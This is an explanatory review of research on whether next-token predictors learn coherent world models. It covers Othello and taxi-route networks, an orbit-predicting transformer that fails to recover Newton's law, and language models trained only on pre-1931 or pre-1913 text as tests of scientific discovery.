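*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined why a network trained only to predict the next move would track discs that may not matter until much later. In ordinary training, a mistake at move 40 also adjusts the calculations the network did at move 10. The paper compared this with "myopic" training, in which a mistake adjusts only the calculations done at that same move. The myopic network was much worse at representing the board and also worse at predicting moves. Ordinary next-token training therefore also rewards calculations that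 help predict later moves.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network could learn a city's map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated a route for each on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north, north". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets.

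The networks trained on taxi routes did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe could find the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of start and destination 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets, heading for the same destination, have the same possible next turns, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The researchers generated 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the network, given the second route, assigned every turn in them a probability above 1%. The network trained on shortest routes passed for only 10% of route pairs, and the one trained on random walks passed for 50%.

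The test is harsh because rare errors cause many failures. Thirty continuations of 40 turns each contain 1,200 turns, so a network that was inconsistent at one turn in 2,000 would fail about 45% of the pairs. The test is also a little unfair to the network trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of such routes would give a legal but wasteful turn a probability of zero, and many of the test routes wander in ways the network had never seen.

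Reconstructed street maps also show that the problem is real. Vafa and colleagues worked out the streets implied by 6,400 generated routes, adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise make sense. The map for the random-walk network included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

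The researchers also tested the network with forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a different legal turn and let it carry on. They did the same to the two original Othello networks, substituting other legal moves. The table shows how often the whole route or game was valid.

| Training data | Pairs treated alike | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
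|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the routes would include one. About a third failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

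In both domains, the network trained on random behaviour did much better than the one trained on purposeful behaviour. Good drivers and good players use only a small part of the possible routes and positions, so predicting their behaviour requires a network to learn little about the rest. Random data include many ways of reaching the same location or board position. This is somewhat discouraging for language models, because people write text with a purpose.

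Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. Yet when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases. These models are several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Do changed objectives help?

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on shortest-path taxi routes to predict several turns ahead instead of one. In theory, this makes a network's internal states more similar for routes that lead to the same future. It can also create false links. When a toy network learned the paths A–C–E and B–D–E by predicting two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D, which was in neither path.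 To prevent this, they added a penalty for differences between the network's forecast of its later internal state and the state it reaches after reading the real turns.

The best version treated 14.3% of pairs alike, up from 10.8%, and produced valid routes 73.3% of the time with 1% detours, up from 69.2%. It got slightly worse at telling different places apart. The gain is small compared with the difference between the networks trained on shortest routes and on random walks, although the random-walk network was also larger and had about thirty times as many training routes.

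*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) reports a much larger effect in artificial worlds. One world had 1,024 places and two actions, left and right, that undo each other, so if left leads from place 2 to place 1, right leads from place 1 to place 2. Detkov and Thomson kept 5% of the steps out of training and tested whether networks could infer them from the rest.

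When the training sequences showed every place along the way, the networks learned all the steps they had seen and did no better than chance on the others. Larger networks and longer training didn't help. When the sequences hid the intermediate places, so that the network had to combine actions internally, average accuracy on the missing steps rose to 96% for three kinds of rule. Neither method worked for rules such as "three steps bring you back to the start". With sequences of two actions, accuracy was 95% for steps that followed directly from the data, 49% for those that required inferring another missing step first, and 15% one level further on, though longer sequences helped.

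The same contrast appeared in language models trained on facts about families. After learning sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models correctly answered about 1% of questions about the implied facts. After sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they correctly answered 73% of questions about grandparents. Neither wording taught them that if Ines is Dana's parent, Dana is Ines's child.

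Othello-GPT may have succeeded partly because its input lists only the moves, not the board, so the network has to combine the moves itself. But the taxi networks' input also left out the current location, so hiding the state is evidently not enough to guarantee success.

### Why near-perfect prediction was not enough

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence has recovered the whole world that generates them. Near-perfect accuracy guarantees much less. Their example is a game like Connect 4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is closed only once it is full.

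Two states can allow the same next moves but different moves much later. A network that confuses them does almost as well on its training task, and tests with a later method, the inductive bias probe, showed signs of this confusion in Othello networks. The taxi network trained on shortest routes could get nearly every turn right without learning that different routes meet at the same corner. Its errors became obvious only when a detour took it off those routes.

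Othello-GPT shows that a network trained to predict moves can develop an internal representation of the board that nobody supplied, and that it uses this representation to choose its predictions. The result comes from one small world with fixed rules, after training on 20 million randomly played games. A network's prediction score can't show whether its internal representation is also accurate in situations its training data rarely cover.

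## A network trained on planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but they didn't explain why orbits have this shape, and they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r². He derived Kepler's ellipses from this and his laws of motion, and the same formulas work for cannonballs, tides and satellites.

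Ellipses and gravity predict where Mars will be next year about equally well, so you can't tell from the loss of a network trained to predict orbits which of the two it has learned, if either. To tell them apart, you need a new kind of question, such as how strongly the sun pulls on Mars. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) put such questions to a network that had learned to predict orbits.

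### The network and its predictions

The network trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of half to five times the sun's mass. The planets were so light that the simulation ignored their pull on each other. The network received the positions of the star and planets at one-week intervals in half of the systems and six-month intervals in the other half. The training data totaled 20 billion tokens.

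Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). A bin is about 2 million kilometres wide, so the earth's orbit is 140 bins across. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters.

The network predicted orbits very well, including those in solar systems that weren't in its training data. Its R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move. At a hundred steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

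### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a new task. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and covered only the strength of the force. For 1,000 of these systems, the network was given the true force at two points of the orbit and had to predict it at the others. The masses don't change within a system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces the network's answers from the two masses and the distance. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

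| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's forces |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, the researchers used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search explains the wrong formulas.

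The individual formulas probably mean little. A search that can use sines and exponentials will find some formula even for noise, and a different one for the next sample. The table is good evidence that the network's forces follow no simple law, but it doesn't show that the network learned five different laws of gravity.

The result also held in an easier setting with two bodies of similar mass, where the best formula was m₁/e^r. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but its network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

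### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule a learner infers reveals its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to choose. A network that has learned how a world works should choose rules that depend on the state of that world.

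In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa compares the simplest case to a frog that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. Suppose the frog starts on the first of five pads, and a network has learned to predict the next call from the earlier ones. After either "right, right, left" or "stay, right", the frog is on the second pad.

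The researchers toss a coin for each pad to give it a 0 or a 1. They label 100 sequences of calls with the 0 or 1 of the pad where the frog ends up, and fine-tune the network on these examples. Then they have it label new sequences. They repeat the procedure 100 times, each time with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the original network.

If the network tracks the pad, its answers for "right, right, left" and "stay, right" should agree every time, however the coins landed. Its answers for sequences that end on two different pads should agree only about half the time, because a separate coin flip decided the answer for each pad. The probe doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, since 100 examples may not be enough to determine the correct answer.

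This gives two scores, one for treating identical states alike and one for telling different states apart. Both run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. They need to be read together, because a network that always answers 0 gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second.

The table gives scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running summary. The "before" scores are for networks fine-tuned from random weights, and the "after" scores are for networks that had first learned to predict the next token.

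| Task and network | Same state alike, before | after | Different states apart, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pads, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Five pads, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Every network's top predictions were always legal for the pads and legal at least 99% of the time for Othello. The scores were high with two or three pads and fell with more. In Othello, learning to predict moves made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

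The networks mostly confused boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart pairs of these boards, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves.

A network can use an internal board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something new from 100 examples, so this result need not contradict the experiments in which researchers read and edited Othello-GPT's internal board. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for telling boards apart rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

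In another test, the researchers trained networks to identify which player has more discs on the board. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, and one that started from random weights got 75.4%, so predicting moves did teach the network something about the board that it could reuse.

An orbit's state is a list of continuous quantities (masses, velocities and positions), so the researchers used simple linear functions of these quantities instead of the coin tosses. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

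### Smooth coordinates and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network must learn the order of the bins from the data, including that bin 3,000 is closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000.

They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this order only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Newton's law of gravitation depends on the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise coordinates.

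In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error scaled roughly as V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. Making the network's lists of numbers longer than about eight entries hardly reduced the error.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers can avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when the network generates an orbit from its own slightly wrong positions. In their tests, the errors soon sent planets into the sun or off to infinity.

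To fix this, the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers beat those that used tokens at every amount of training data tested.

But the network still didn't represent forces precisely. When its window covered the last 100 positions, probes could read the shape and direction of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the researchers cut the window to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They describe the network with the long window as Keplerian and the one with the short window as Newtonian.

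If nothing pulled on a planet, it would repeat its last step. Gravity changes the next step by approximately the acceleration times the square of the time between observations. In the units used by Liu and colleagues, that change is 0.04 for a planet at distance 1 from the sun and 0.01 at distance 2. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate this change to predict the next one, which amounts to calculating the force, whereas a network that sees 100 positions can fit a curve to them and continue it.

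The Keplerian network also predicted better, especially many steps ahead, because it can use many positions, so an error in any one matters less. This is a serious problem for the hope that better prediction leads to deeper laws, since lowering the prediction error in this experiment moved the network away from Newton's law. The network produced the force only when it was restricted by people who knew what kind of law they were looking for.

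The restriction also depended on a simplified world, in which every star pulled with the same strength and all observations were the same short time apart. In the original data the star's mass varied, and two positions don't reveal it, so a network that saw only two couldn't have predicted the next one accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one time scale. They also point out that a probe finds the force only if someone knows to look for it, and that the network never outputs a law.

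### Whether fine-tuning damaged the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original network had learned a good deal of physics, but the fine-tuning used to test it erased that knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a linear readout of the force from one of its deeper layers.

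On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the computation. Retraining only the network's last layer gave 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, gave 0.05.

The damage was mostly in the deeper layers. The neurons that changed most during fine-tuning carried less information about a planet's speed and distance, but as much as before about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data. The examples from our solar system all have the same star, so the network could reduce its loss with shortcuts that work only there.

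Their experiments on simulated gas show that fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. None of their networks had learned to predict a supernova explosion well, and a linear readout of the energy from the unchanged networks was off by about 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to about 18%, because it taught the networks the task from scratch.

This is a good reason to distrust fine-tuning as a measure of what a network already contains, but it explains less about the table of five laws. The laws came from fine-tuning on thousands of simulated systems with many different stars, so the data weren't narrow in this way.

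The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it appears that the network learned Newton's law. The linear readout was wrong by about 25% on average, even though the network predicts positions almost perfectly. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted has a 1/r² term plus an extra expression that depends on the distance and the star's mass. A readout also recovered the force fairly well from the Keplerian networks of Liu and colleagues, presumably because a network that tracks a planet's distance has most of the information needed to estimate the force. As with the Othello board, a stronger test would be to change the network's internal representation of the force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

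The dispute is partly over what it means to have learned a law. Vafa and colleagues test whether the network applies the law when it has to learn a new task, while Internò and colleagues test whether someone can extract the relevant quantities from it. A network could pass the second test and fail the first, just as a student can remember all the facts in a chapter but be unable to use them to solve a new problem.

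### Large general models

The orbit network was trained only on orbits, and ellipses are enough to predict those. Large language models are trained on text about orbits, cannonballs and tides, and a single law that covers all of them might lower the loss more than a separate rule for each. These models may therefore be more likely to learn such a law, but none of these orbit experiments tests this. Language models' training text also includes Newton's law, so a correct answer about gravity doesn't show that they could have discovered it.

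Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment with three 2025 language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". The models had to fill in the other outcomes for five solar systems.

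Most of the answers were poor. The formula that best fitted the forces from o3 and Gemini was m₁, and for Claude it was 1/(m₂ − 0.50). The task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the published prompt, multiplying either of the first two known outcomes by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212, and dividing this number by any other squared distance gives the missing outcome. The models knew the inverse-square law from their training text but evidently didn't apply it to unlabelled numbers. In the MIT article, Vafa asks of such systems only "have they done it so far?", and newer models have since overtaken all three.

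*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours, so that recalling Newton's laws isn't enough. In some worlds gravity weakens unusually fast with distance, and others have invisible particles or forces that change over time. The model can place test particles, observe their noisy paths and try out candidate laws over several rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The model passes if the program predicts new paths with a normalised error below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by people.

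Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and half of them with five. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 22% with one and 36% with five. Both ran at default settings, so Wiemann and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound on what the models can do. The results are much better than the orbit network's, since the models had to find and explain unfamiliar laws. Both failed mostly in worlds with hidden structure, such as several species of particle or an extra dimension, often because they did too few experiments.

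The gap between Kepler and Newton appeared here too. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of all the models, and its error kept falling as it got more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving significantly after four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. Claude's explanations kept improving, and with 16 rounds they were better than GPT-5.5's. (Another Claude model graded the explanations, but it preferred GPT-5.5's in the shorter tests, so simple favouritism is unlikely.)

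These models had post-training as well as training in next-token prediction, and they could choose their own experiments. Their successes therefore show that systems built on a text predictor can find some unfamiliar laws, but not how much of that ability came from prediction. A stricter test of prediction alone would train a model on text written before a law was discovered, such as Einstein's theory of gravity, and then check whether the model can find that law.

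## Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained language models only on text from before a certain date, so that the models can't recall what people discovered later.

An easier but less reliable way to prevent recall is to hide the names from an ordinary model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, some from the history of science and some invented, and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time with replacement names, where guessing would give 50%. But it got one historical pair right every time, with or without the real names, perhaps because the formulas identified the episode.

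That pair was Albert Einstein's relativity and a rival idea from Hendrik Lorentz. Physicists had believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, but an 1887 experiment failed to detect the earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's theory did not need the ether and fitted the experiment equally well.

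In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed what he called the Einstein Test. According to Asia Business Daily, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that succeeded would be an artificial general intelligence.

A more detailed protocol followed in May 2026. A committee would choose a breakthrough without telling the developers and assemble the knowledge that preceded it. The testers would describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time and supply the results of any experiment that was possible then. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one. The testers would have to avoid pointing out clues that seem crucial only in hindsight.

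Researchers can check a model's answer against an old discovery because they already know the right answer. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that a computer alone can't settle a question about nature, because a new theory still has to be tested against observations that nobody has made. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a physicist who worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed an approach to quantum gravity that no experimental evidence can yet confirm. For general relativity, such evidence came in 1919, when astronomers observing a solar eclipse found that the sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate.

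### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. For comparison, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation.

talkie did about as well as its twin on basic tests of language understanding and numeracy, and worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The basic abilities of language models therefore don't seem to depend on anything special about the web.

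Levine and colleagues also tested models of various sizes on Python, a programming language created decades after 1930. They gave each model a standard set of programming problems, with a few solved examples in the prompt. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if any of them worked. This is a generous measure, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would pass 63% of the time.

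The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly as they got bigger. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example. In one problem, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that copied examples with small random changes could also find a one-character edit in 100 attempts. People also already knew how to reverse an addition in 1930, so only the notation was outside the training text.

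They also measured the model's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise shows that the cutoff had an effect, but loss is a poor measure of foresight, because a sentence about a satellite launch contains unfamiliar words as well as an unfamiliar event.

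talkie's own forecasts sound like 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes its picture of 2026, in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days. Asked about a second world war, the model answered that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. One would expect this from a predictor that matches the mix of opinions in its data.

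Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, and their project page still describes it as a plan. In September, *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, still had only the existing talkie to test, which was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. That should have been its strength. *Chronologic* attributes this to the fact that a model trained on a century of old text doesn't necessarily learn to tell the decades apart.

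### Leaks and bad transcription

Later text can leak into the training data when an old book has a modern introduction or a library catalogue gives the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but an earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, yet it had answered that no second world war was coming. A model can evidently absorb later facts without using them to answer a direct question, so leaks are hard to rule out.

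Post-training can also introduce modern influences. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but they also had Anthropic's Claude judge its replies. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the list format of modern web articles.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions to keep modern text out of the training data for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library, and removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. For instruction tuning, every answer had to come from an old document and use only words from that document, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

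They then tested TypewriterLM and other vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. The vintage models' loss began to rise around their cutoff dates, while the loss of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly flat. They also asked each model to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. Another AI system graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and some further knowledge of the event, and the looser one required only the further knowledge.

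| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best strict score | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leaks may be larger than they look, because TypewriterLM could say something informative about only a fifth of the events before 1913, even though its books presumably cover most of them. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events would be somewhere in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears only a few times and would be harder to recall. Even a small leak matters for the Einstein Test, because a single encyclopedia article on relativity could explain a success.

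Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later text into TypewriterLM's training data to errors in the library catalogue. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the catalogue dated some journals by the year the series began, so volumes published half a century later passed the date filter.

Old text also has to be scanned and transcribed, and conventional transcription software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcribes more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, so the models would no longer be trained only on old text. The talkie team is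 therefore building its own transcription system to avoid this problem.

### Nineteenth-century physics and its contradictions

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a direct attempt at the kind of discovery Hassabis has in mind. Hla trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of text, nominally from before 1900, and then on physics texts. Hla then used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why 19th-century physics couldn't explain certain observations. The Hugging Face page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the photoelectric effect (light knocks electrons out of metal), the spectrum of the glow from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The first two led physicists to quantum theory.

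Later versions scored higher on the project's own physics test, but the improvement is hard to interpret. If the reward favours answers that resemble the modern explanation, the training itself teaches the model some 20th-century physics. The choice of puzzles also gives the model a hint, because physicists in 1900 didn't know which of their many open problems would overturn existing theory.

Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* mentions that the standard base model, apparently the one behind the version above, was trained on some text from after 1900. Hla has since trained another series from a stricter base model.

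### Could prediction error lead to general relativity?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models can't pass the Einstein Test and that more data wouldn't change this. Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly. Its assumption that all bodies fall at the same rate had passed tests to one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A learner that only reduces its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it towards a new theory of space and time.

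A rough calculation supports him on this point. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which shifts the orbit by roughly 12,000 kilometres. The network that learned planetary orbits divided space into bins about 2 million kilometres wide, so a century's discrepancy is less than 1% of the width of one bin.

A perfect predictor would still detect a small error in Newton's theory, because its losses add up over all observations. Suppose Newton's prediction is off by a tenth of the typical measurement error each time. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the extra loss is 0.72 × 0.1², or about 0.007 bits per observation. That barely changes the average loss, but it adds up to about 720 bits over 100,000 observations. By then the predictor would favor an exact theory even if that theory's program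 were 500 bits longer than Newton's.

But the predictor would probably favor a wrong theory that fits the data exactly. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit amounts to one number, and a program that adds this number to Newton's law might need only a few dozen extra bits. The patched law fits Mercury's orbit as well as general relativity does, so the predictor would give it much more weight. Only a new kind of observation, such as the bending of starlight, could distinguish the two theories.

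One reply is that a theory can be preferable without predicting better. General relativity explains gravity and inertia together, and a single theory may be a shorter description than two separate ones. Solomonoff's scheme gives shorter programs more weight from the start, so it needs no error signal to favor a shorter theory. Zahavy answers that simplicity often becomes visible only in retrospect. Einstein went through abandoned equations and a complicated draft theory in 1913 before he reached general relativity. A system that seeks compression might prefer to add a planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, because curved geometry makes the description longer before it makes it shorter.

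It is hard to say whether general relativity was the shorter description in 1911. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity acts on are separate quantities that happen to be equal, whereas in Einstein's the equality follows from the theory. This saves little, because a program for Newton's theory could state the equality in very little code. But Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, so a program covering all of physics would have needed some correction. General relativity also requires the geometry of curved space, which mathematicians had already worked out, so a model that had learned it from their books wouldn't need extra code for it.

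Zahavy's argument is stronger against real networks than against the perfect predictor. The perfect predictor weighs every program at once, so it doesn't need a route to the right one. Ordinary training adjusts a network in small steps that lower its loss, and is unlikely to go through years of worse theories to reach a better one. The orbit experiments also suggest this, since one network moved further from Newton's law as its predictions improved.

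However, this argument is about training, and a trained model can also reason about a question in its prompt. Einstein didn't need a large prediction error to look for a new theory either. Zahavy concedes that a language model might notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of light, and that it could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's principles. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations. But he denies that they can invent an explanation with no precedent in language.

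Zahavy's example is Einstein's idea that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and that gravity and acceleration therefore feel the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein got this idea by imagining a bodily sensation, which he says a text model can't do, and he hopes that acting in simulated worlds will give AI this ability. This is the weakest part of his argument. Einstein's idea fits in a sentence, and books from before 1911 describe plenty of falls, lifts and accelerating trains. Zahavy offers a historical case but no experiment showing that a model couldn't reach the idea by combining such descriptions.

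Next-token prediction also requires models to give some probability to statements that nobody has written, which is how they make up people's birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that discoveries must come from the same unseen statements. It found, in two families of models, that a larger share of facts appearing only once in the training data also led to more discoveries. So a model can propose something new without an error signal, but telling the few true proposals from the many false ones is harder.

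Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think the skill AI lacks is asking the right question. They observe that physics advanced from predicting patterns to finding general principles, while AI's best-known contributions have gone from programs that search for equations to programs that predict proteins and weather very accurately but provide little understanding.

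### Why a failure would be weak evidence

None of the vintage models is close to being a competent physicist. Luo and colleagues gave several base models multiple-choice questions in grade-school science, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
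| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The base version of GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. When a model can't answer school questions, its failure to invent quantum theory is not evidence for or against prediction as a method. Some of the gap between models trained on old text and modern models comes from the modern wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the prose style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, still 14 points above TypewriterLM's.

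The best current systems are far stronger still. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). These problems tested known methods, so they cannot replace the Einstein Test, but a system probably needs to be able to use a theory before it can replace it.

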